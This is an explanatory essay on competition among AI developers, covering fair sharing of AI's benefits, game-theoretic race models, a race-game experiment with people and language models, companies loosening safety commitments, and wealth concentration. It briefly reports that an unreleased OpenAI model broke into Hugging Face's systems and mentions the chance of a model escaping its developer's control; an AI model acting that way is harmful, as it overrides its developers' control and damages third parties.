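# Competition to build powerful AI, and rules to share its benefits fairly

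## What is the AI race, and what would a fair share of its benefits mean?

Powerful AI is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work as well as or better than skilled people. Writers also call it transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they call systems far beyond human ability superintelligence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, describes powerful AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He judged in June 2026 that another year or two of progress at the same pace would probably produce it. Several companies and the governments of the United States and China want to get there first. If machines come to do most valuable work, who will receive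 the income from that work, and who will decide what the machines do?

### The developers and the race

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. As of December 2026, the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. Gul (2026) names the same three in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, and lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as other American companies with their own models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts only Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, because their best public models tie on an independent capability index and each company is worth well over a trillion dollars.

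China has many more companies in the race and no single leader. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also maintain families of models, and Gul counts dozens of competitive companies. Even Meituan, a food-delivery firm, joined in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Chow (2026) reported in July that Chinese advances had increased the pressure on American developers, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

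Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, remarks that the companies dislike the word "race" in public, but he thinks it plainly fits because they chase AGI, talent and the top test scores. In a stricter sense, a race is competition in which arriving first is worth so much that each developer is pressed to go faster than it would choose alone. The extreme case is a winner-take-all contest, in which the first or best competitor gets nearly the whole prize. In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." Eight years later, the company's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), conceded in *Built for broad benefit* that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape." The stakes look even higher between countries.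 Amodei compares a nation three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, and a government that accepts this comparison has reason to hurry.

The present contest fits the stricter sense only in part. The leaders are close together, and no company has yet turned a lead into anything like the whole market. Siegler thought in August 2026 that the frontier looked more like a motor race under a caution flag, with drivers slowing down, although no formal agreement bound the developers. The United States and China may also have different goals. Gul describes American developers as aiming at AGI and China as caring more about practical uses and spreading them through its economy. The policy researcher Miles Brundage raised an older doubt in comments reproduced in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*. He observed that arms races are everywhere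 in a capitalist economy, and that developers may invest in safety for selfish reasons if customers reward it, a possibility that simple race models leave out.

### Where the money would come from

Entering the race is very expensive, mostly because of compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion.

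Whether the winners can earn such sums back depends partly on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can run and adapt it. Most American frontier developers keep their parameters private and sell access to their models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They warn that the leaders' profit margins would fall sharply if open models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price.

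Those margins are partly what economists call rent, which is profit above what a business needs to keep going, earned from scarcity or market power. Suppose a developer could cover its costs and give its investors a normal return by charging $10 for a task, but charges $30 because no rival can do it. The extra $20 is rent, and a capable open-weight competitor would eliminate most of it.

The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. When a company replaces salaried staff with AI, the money that paid their wages goes instead to the AI developer, the owner of the chips, the company's shareholders, or customers through lower prices. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) point out that few people own much capital, so a falling labor share would, other things equal, widen inequality. They also warn that economists are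 far from agreeing on how concentrated the AI industry will become.

### Money, access and the power to decide

Income and wealth, access to AI, and the power to decide how people build and use it can all be unequal, but one can be shared more evenly than the others. Parekh writes that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free. That is wide access for such a new technology, but those users own almost none of it and have no vote on what the next model will be trained to do.

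A policy can therefore reduce one inequality without reducing the others. A monthly payment to every citizen would raise incomes without giving anyone a say in how AI companies are run. Publishing a model's weights widens access, but running a large model still takes compute, and access does not replace the income of a translator who has lost her clients. A regulator with real authority shifts control over decisions without redistributing money. Altman (2026) draws part of this distinction in *Our principles*, where he writes that, besides giving everyone access, society must ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes." O’Keefe said in a talk that the Windfall Clause, a proposed binding promise by companies to give away a set share of extremely large profits, deals with the benefits of AI and does not address control.

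Wealth and power are hard to separate, however. O'Keefe and his co-authors expect great wealth to bring cultural and political power. Political power can also bring wealth. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes a regime that uses automated security and surveillance to survive without the support of the public or wider elites, and can then take a larger share of national output. Payments to citizens would be insecure under such a regime because the recipients would have no means of defending them.

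### From the common good principle to mission statements

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed the common good principle, the best-known version of the idea that advanced AI should benefit everyone. Under this principle, developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow widely shared ethical ideals. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it. He also saw that people did not yet take the prospect of superintelligence seriously enough for a joint project, so proposing a principle might be the right first step.

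The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, built on this idea in its *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), which asks how the gains from AI can spread globally rather than stay with the handful of people who developed it. In an interview the institute published, one speaker repeated Bostrom's point that people should establish the expectation of sharing before anyone has "a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it."

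OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, used similar language from the start. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording in its tax filings. Every filing for 2016 to 2023 includes the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible." The filing for 2024 says only that OpenAI will ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity." Critics have mostly noticed the removal of "safely," but the loss of "evenly" matters more for how the gains are shared. If a few thousand shareholders grew immensely rich and everyone else got a somewhat better assistant, that would meet the new aim but not the old one. OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal," and Altman and Pachocki still want everyone to have an opportunity for "a meaningful share" of the prosperity, though that is a weaker aim than everyone having a share.

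The company's ownership also changed. Gioino reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now holds 26% of the business and Microsoft 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. She describes this as a loss of control by the nonprofit, but OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the for-profit business. A minority owner can keep control if the company's rules allow it, so the 26% is better read as the Foundation's share of the financial returns than as a measure of its control.

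Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Shareholders may test that purpose. The company will probably have to ask them for patience in its early years on the stock market because it is burning through billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Amodei also points to an independent trust that is meant to hold the company to its mission. He attaches more conditions to sharing between countries than Bostrom does. He proposes that a coalition of democracies share the benefits among its members and admit other states as they meet its standards, in the hope that the whole world eventually joins. None of these statements commits a company to a particular sum.

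### Why the public might have a claim, and why it might not

Supporters of sharing have to explain why people who neither built nor paid for AI should receive part of what it earns. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed public ownership of half of the largest AI companies, gives the explanation that is easiest to understand. He says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created. Models do learn from text and images that other people made. But every inventor draws on inherited knowledge, and nobody thinks Newton's heirs own a share of every bridge. The developers also added something costly of their own. Ortutay reports that Anthropic is still unprofitable under standard accounting rules, and its investors will lose heavily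 if its enormous spending on compute does not pay off.

That reply justifies a large profit but not an unlimited one. An investor who puts equal sums into ten ventures, nine of which fail, needs the tenth to return more than ten times its stake to make a profit. But anything beyond what was needed to attract the investment is rent. Nobody knows that amount in advance, and a government that sets the limit on profit too low will discourage the next venture. The collective-knowledge argument also supports a broader policy than the one Sanders proposes. If the knowledge belongs to humanity, everyone has a claim to a share, yet his fund would pay Americans.

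A second ground for sharing the benefits is risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might destroy humanity, she shares that risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she receive some of the benefit if things go well. They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider arranging for people to be compensated for risks that others impose on them, especially when the victims would be dead and could not be compensated afterward. In a footnote, they caution that innovators also create benefits for which nobody pays them, so a rule that charged them for the risks and ignored those benefits could produce worse incentives than no rule at all.

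The gains of existing users count here. Someone who gets free medical explanations or tutoring from a chatbot has already received part of the benefit, and neither company profits nor national accounts capture its full value. This is a weak reply to the girl in Azerbaijan, since she doesn't use any of these tools. The argument also depends on prices staying low. O'Keefe warns that if AI becomes a natural monopoly or oligopoly, higher prices would transfer value from consumers to shareholders.

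Bostrom and colleagues also expect luck to matter in a period of rapid technical change, when some people will "make lucky bets" and others will see their skills and investments lose value through no particular mistake. They argue that sharing the gains would insure people against bad luck. If ten people have equal prospects and one of them will receive $10 million, sharing gives each person $1 million for certain, the same average as the lottery. Since the first million improves a life far more than the tenth, nearly everyone should prefer to share. They apply the same reasoning to power, arguing that most people would rather be certain of control over their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

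The insurance argument was stronger in 2014. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now know that they are likelier than most to be the ones paying, so they have little reason to agree to share the gains. Some uncertainty remains, since Meituan's model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the month of its release. The moral version of the argument does not require companies to be ignorant of their prospects. It rests on the veil of ignorance, an idea Bostrom and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. One can put that question to a company that does know its place. A defender of the winners will still answer that skill and effort were involved, and that fewer people would enter a contest if the prize were shared out beforehand.

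The last of the usual grounds for claiming a share of AI's benefits is lost work. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that AI could leave people unable to earn a living however willing they are to work or retrain, and that voters across the political spectrum are kinder to people who are out of work through no fault of their own. O'Keefe also raises the standard objection that people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted mass unemployment from new machines, which he calls the Luddite fallacy. Amodei thinks this time may differ because AI substitutes for human thinking so broadly, but he claims only "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss. A claim based on lost work is best treated like unemployment insurance, which pays out only if and when the loss occurs.

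Sharing might also be very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year and better health care. For eight billion people, the cash alone comes to $320 trillion, which implies a world economy of $6.4 quadrillion, dozens of times today's. At that level, even slight generosity would transform most lives, and the difference between giving 0.1% and nothing would matter more than the difference between giving 1% and 10%. The argument doesn't work at ordinary growth rates, and it could fail even in a rich world. *Superintelligence 28* notes that people may tire of extra wealth less quickly if it can buy them more years of life.

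### Four things "fair" can mean

Suppose a fund had $1 trillion a year to give away. Equal shares would give each of eight billion people $125. If fairness means compensating people who lose out, and AI had cost 20 million people their careers, each of them could receive $50,000 and nobody else would get anything. If fairness means giving priority to the worst off, the money would go to the poorest tenth of humanity, at $1,250 each. If fairness means a say in decisions, handing out the money would not achieve it, because people would still lack a vote or a veto.

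The reasons for sharing AI's benefits support different ways of dividing them. Shared knowledge and shared risk suggest equal shares for everyone in the world. Lost work suggests compensation, which could easily favor a dismissed programmer in California over a farm laborer who never had a job that AI could take. The declining value of extra money is the most direct reason to give priority to the worst off. O'Keefe and colleagues cite it as a reason to dislike inequality even for people who see nothing wrong with inequality in itself. Giving priority to the worst off would help the laborer first, but the programmer could reasonably object that she is the one who was harmed.

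A say in decisions could mean control over one's own life or, more ambitiously, over AI companies. Bostrom and colleagues argue for the first, through guaranteed rights that leave individuals a decent degree of control over their lives. People could have those rights without voting on AI. Sanders wants a public commission to hold voting shares in the companies, so that it could block what they do. But an American commission would answer to Americans, and the girl in Azerbaijan would have no more influence over it than she has over a company's board. Giving this power to a government isn't automatically safe either. Amodei doubts that AI can be fully entrusted to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

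## Does competition make developers cut safety?

In its Charter, OpenAI worried about a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. That worry assumes that precautions slow development and that developers will give them up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses these assumptions in a short mathematical model, which much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes.

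### A race that the careless can win

Each developer in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad it considers a rival's victory. At e = 0 a developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

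Suppose all the developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must choose a level more than Δ lower, so winning is worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the runner-up receives 1 − e if the leader avoids disaster. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To prevent this, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

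With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose s = 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and get a payoff of nearly 0.3, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. Both would do better if both were completely safe. The leader would still win, its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1, and the runner-up's would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. But the runner-up could then cut its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.2.

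Enmity matters as much as the lead. At an enmity of 0.2, the same leader could maintain complete safety. This is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) later added profit-sharing to the model, to make losing less bad.

### More rivals and more information

Extra competitors raise the average risk because they shrink the leader's lead over the second-placed developer. If each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.8 and enmity stays at 0.8, two developers produce an average lead of 0.27 and an average disaster risk of 67%. With five developers, the average lead falls to 0.13 and the risk rises to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each developer knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely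 to win against many competitors.

Information can also make the race more dangerous. In the two-developer example, the risk is only 50% if neither developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Without that information, a small cut in safety slightly improves a developer's chance of winning but adds risk in every race it would have won anyway. A developer that knows a rival is just behind has more reason to make the same cut, because it can decide the race. A developer that knows it is far ahead can take more care, but in this example the added risk in close races outweighs the reduced risk in the others.

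This result depends on the highest score always winning. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* varies that assumption, so that a small lead may give only a small advantage. It finds that public knowledge of everyone's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer. The current race looks more like the less decisive kind, because the leaders are close and none has won outright.

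### Does a shared disaster hold developers back?

Developers in the Armstrong model choose once and never see how a rival responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster threatens both firms whenever the leader's capability gets ahead of safety. Both firms race if that danger is low, but if it is high, the leader stops out of self-interest to let safety catch up. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

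*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite about large dangers, that developers race no matter how terrible the shared catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a developer that holds back suffers the same catastrophe and also loses the prize. The argument therefore depends on whether holding back changes what the rival does.

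*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, trust between firms matters as well as being able to see what a rival is doing. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes.

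### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the pressure to race among three developers, who each decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at one developer ruins all three. When the developers race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a single limit on research, set to maximize their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

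Gan then calculated how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept it. (For small risks, 1% on this scale is about one percentage point.) Developers acting together would accept the delay for a 0.25% reduction, which makes up for receiving their profits later (discounting). A developer acting alone also ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, which adds 0.5%. Competition adds another 7.5%, because a month's delay improves the rivals' odds of winning the commercial prize. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the developers would require if they acted together.

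The share of the problem caused by the contest depends on the order of the calculation, so it is not always nine tenths. If Gan first gives out the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer helps to win it, the risk falls most of the way to the coordinated level. If he first makes each developer count all the harm from its own research, removing the contest afterward closes much less of the gap. The two pressures multiply because a developer that counts only a third of the harm finds every advantage of speed three times as attractive.

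| Result in Gan's model | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk under a common limit | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The 7.5% figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of the AI industry. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each developer also spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research, so the model covers haste but not skipped safety tests. It is most useful for checking reasoning about why developers race. If they really are moving that fast despite such a large danger, impatience and disregard for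 others can't explain it without a strong contest.

### People and language models in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played an online race for money. Each participant ran a company against one rival and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could lose everything in a setback, and the risk grew with its share of Unsafe rounds, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

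In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. Each is tempted to choose Unsafe, because a player who does so just once beats a Safe rival and collects 110.4 points, with only a 10% risk of losing them even under the highest cap. If both players always choose Unsafe under that cap, each can expect just 6.8 points. Under the 10% cap, always choosing Unsafe gives each player 61.2 points on average, slightly more than always choosing Safe.

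The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% caps, and their appetite for risk, tested separately, did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the rival's last move was the best predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

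The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did tend to choose Unsafe more often, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Measuring that would require a comparison group playing alone, especially because Unsafe paid more in every round even without the prize.

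A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared 420 of their records with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People's play was also much more varied, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always under the lowest cap and almost never under the highest, which fits the payoffs fairly well.

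These results are weak evidence of how a company would behave. Describing a model's imaginary executive as a risk-taker rather than a cautious person raised the model's Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a test of whether a model could follow the game, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races with three, four and five players, so its Unsafe rate did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of the Armstrong prediction.

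### What companies have written and done

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they require. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Those reports are closer to evidence of corner-cutting than the clause is, although automated testing can also shorten a review without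 making it worse.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the promised delays no longer apply if the company believes it isn't ahead of its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments made alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." PC Gamer quotes the policy's argument that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors."

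Two leading companies have thus stated in writing that their precautions depend partly on their rivals' precautions, which is the central assumption of the race models. The texts do not prove that either company dropped a particular safeguard because a rival had done so. They also do not establish motive, since a company that wants to move faster to increase revenue has a reason to blame its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, favors honesty about constraints over promises that companies would not keep, but warns that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

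Gan's model offers one way to check the argument against pausing alone. If one of his three developers slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two also slow down somewhat, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a limit on everyone would achieve. If the prize were smaller, though, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up. The model also assumes that the developers are equally careful to begin with, whereas Anthropic argues that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. The company's argument is much less convincing if the leading developers are in fact about equally careful.

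In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Competition did not prevent this pause, but it followed a breach that embarrassed OpenAI in particular, which is different from holding back because of a danger to everyone.

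### When the careless developer pays

In the Armstrong model a disaster hurts all developers equally, but many real failures do not. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which the risk falls only on the developers that skip precautions. If a disaster in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, ruined only the winner and the runner-up got the whole prize, the runner-up would have a good reason to stay safe and wait for the leader to fail. The leader could then raise its safety to 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, without inviting a challenge, and the risk would fall from 75% to 33%.

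A third is still a lot. According to Bova and colleagues, later work with this type of model found that firms often ignore safety norms to beat their rivals unless policy gives them a reason not to. Participants in the online experiment also faced a purely private risk, and they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Customers can punish careless companies before any disaster happens, which gives companies a reason to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which several businesses buy the same AI system and compete for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking. In the model, competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The company that supplies the AI system may spend too little, however, because the businesses keep part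 of the benefit of a safer product.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the main version of the model has only one AI supplier, so it does not describe a race between frontier developers. The objection is a good one for everyday errors, because a travel agency can count complaints about its chatbot and switch to a better one. But the agency cannot observe a small chance that a future model will escape its developer's control, and buying from a more careful company would not protect it if another company's model escaped.

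### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could encourage one. Researchers who build race models have taken the warning seriously. Bova and colleagues use the word "competition" wherever they can, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the idea that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible development.

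The Armstrong model shows how this could work, because enmity is partly a matter of belief. Amodei's image of swordsmen facing Marines amounts to a claim that enmity between countries is close to 1. If speeches like that raised a government's enmity from 0.2 to 0.8, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would go from no risk of disaster to a 75% risk, even if the technology stayed the same. Expectations would also matter in the middle range that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where firms race or hold back depending on which they expect other firms to do.

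Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this worry to the United States and China. An advisory commission to the US Congress called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the race it was meant to win. Two of the three had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that a country should count this against racing when it decides. They were responding to supporters of racing, who treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which going fast is the better choice whatever the other side does.

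The critique is weaker for companies than for governments. A government has to guess how much a rival's lead would harm it, and alarming language can change that guess. Companies can already see the customers and revenue they stand to lose, and they have kept competing despite disliking the word "race".

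## How could the race concentrate wealth?

The race could concentrate wealth in two ways. A few companies could drive out the rest and charge high prices, so that their shareholders collect rent. Or AI could take over work that now earns people a wage, so that income moves from workers to the owners of chips, software and companies. The second could happen even if dozens of AI companies competed and none of them earned any rent, because most people own little capital. Competition between AI companies reduces rent, but it can also make AI cheap enough to replace workers sooner. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), between the surplus that innovators earn and the changes that a new technology causes in everyone else's wages and returns.

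### How a few companies could end up with the market

Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose a company must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up, each task costs one cent to run, and customers want 100 billion tasks a year whatever the price. A single company could cover its costs by charging 11 cents a task, while five companies with equal shares would each have to charge 51 cents. At 31 cents, the market's yearly revenue exceeds the cost of running the models by $30 billion, enough to pay for training at three companies. If customers always want the best model, each company has a reason to spend more on training than its rivals. Once keeping up costs $20 billion a year, that $30 billion can support only one company.

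*Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, reports that the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. AI developers also depend on suppliers that face little competition. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power. These shares are three years old, and alternatives exist, such as the Chinese chips on which Meituan trained its model.

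A large market share does not prove that a company can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a company may win a large share by being more efficient. Whether customers can leave and new companies can enter matters more than market share.

An early lead could reinforce itself. A company with many customers has more money for its next model, and it can learn from their requests where its current one fails. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed this danger in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). He drew on a 2025 paper by Korinek and Jai Vipra, which argues that AI shares features with earlier technologies that concentrated market power. Data, compute and better models all favor large companies. Barr added that AI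 also speeds up the development of new AI, which may give the leaders an unprecedented advantage. He presented domination by a few companies as a possible scenario rather than a prediction.

AI-assisted research could be the most important feedback, because it could turn a small lead into a large one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They also estimated that effective training compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, was growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a developer three months ahead of a rival would have 1.8 times as much effective training compute. If AI-assisted research tripled the pace of progress, the same three-month lead would give it 5.6 times as much.

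Rivals would have AI researchers too, however. If a leader sells its best model, rivals can use it for research, but keeping the model private means giving up revenue. The OECD brief warns of a middle course, in which developers could offer their most capable models only to selected customers, favoring companies that are already large. All of these arguments depend on followers being unable to copy a leader's progress cheaply. Strong open-weight models already exist, which is a reason to doubt this.

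### How income could move from workers to owners

In an example with invented numbers, the richest tenth of people earn 30% of all labor income and 70% of all capital income, such as profits, dividends and interest. If workers receive 60% of national income and owners of capital receive 40%, the richest tenth gets 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40%, or 46% of all income. If AI reverses the split, so that capital receives 60%, the richest tenth gets 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 54%. Their share rises even if there is no monopoly and nobody acquires a larger share of the capital.

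The size of the effect depends on who owns the capital and whose wages AI reduces:

| Richest tenth's share of labor income | Richest tenth's share of capital income | Its share of all income if capital receives 40% | Its share of all income if capital receives 60% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 70% | 46% | 54% |
| 20% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% | 18% |

AI could reduce the salaries of lawyers and programmers more than those of cleaners. If that cut the richest tenth's share of labor income from 30% to 20% while capital's share rose, their share of all income would rise from 46% to 50% instead of 54%. Barr reports that higher-paid workers appear to be more exposed to generative AI, though AI may help exposed workers as well as replace them. In the last row, every tenth of the population owns the same amount of capital, so the shift to capital makes incomes more equal. Proposals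 for a public wealth fund rest on this reasoning. But in the United States, by Barr's figures, the top tenth of households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%.

A group's income can rise even as its share of the total falls. In the main example, the share going to the other nine tenths of the population falls from 54% to 46%, so they would break even if the economy grew by 17%. If AI doubled the economy, their income would rise by 70% and that of the richest tenth by 135%. These are averages, though, and someone who lives entirely on a salary and loses it could be worse off however much the economy grew.

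Whether better AI raises capital's share of income depends on how much more AI businesses buy as it gets cheaper. Suppose the price of AI work halves. If businesses buy three times as much of it, they spend 50% more on AI. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, leaving a larger part of their budget for workers and everything else. Economists call how readily businesses swap workers for machines when the relative price changes the elasticity of substitution. Cheaper AI raises capital's share only if this elasticity is greater than 1.

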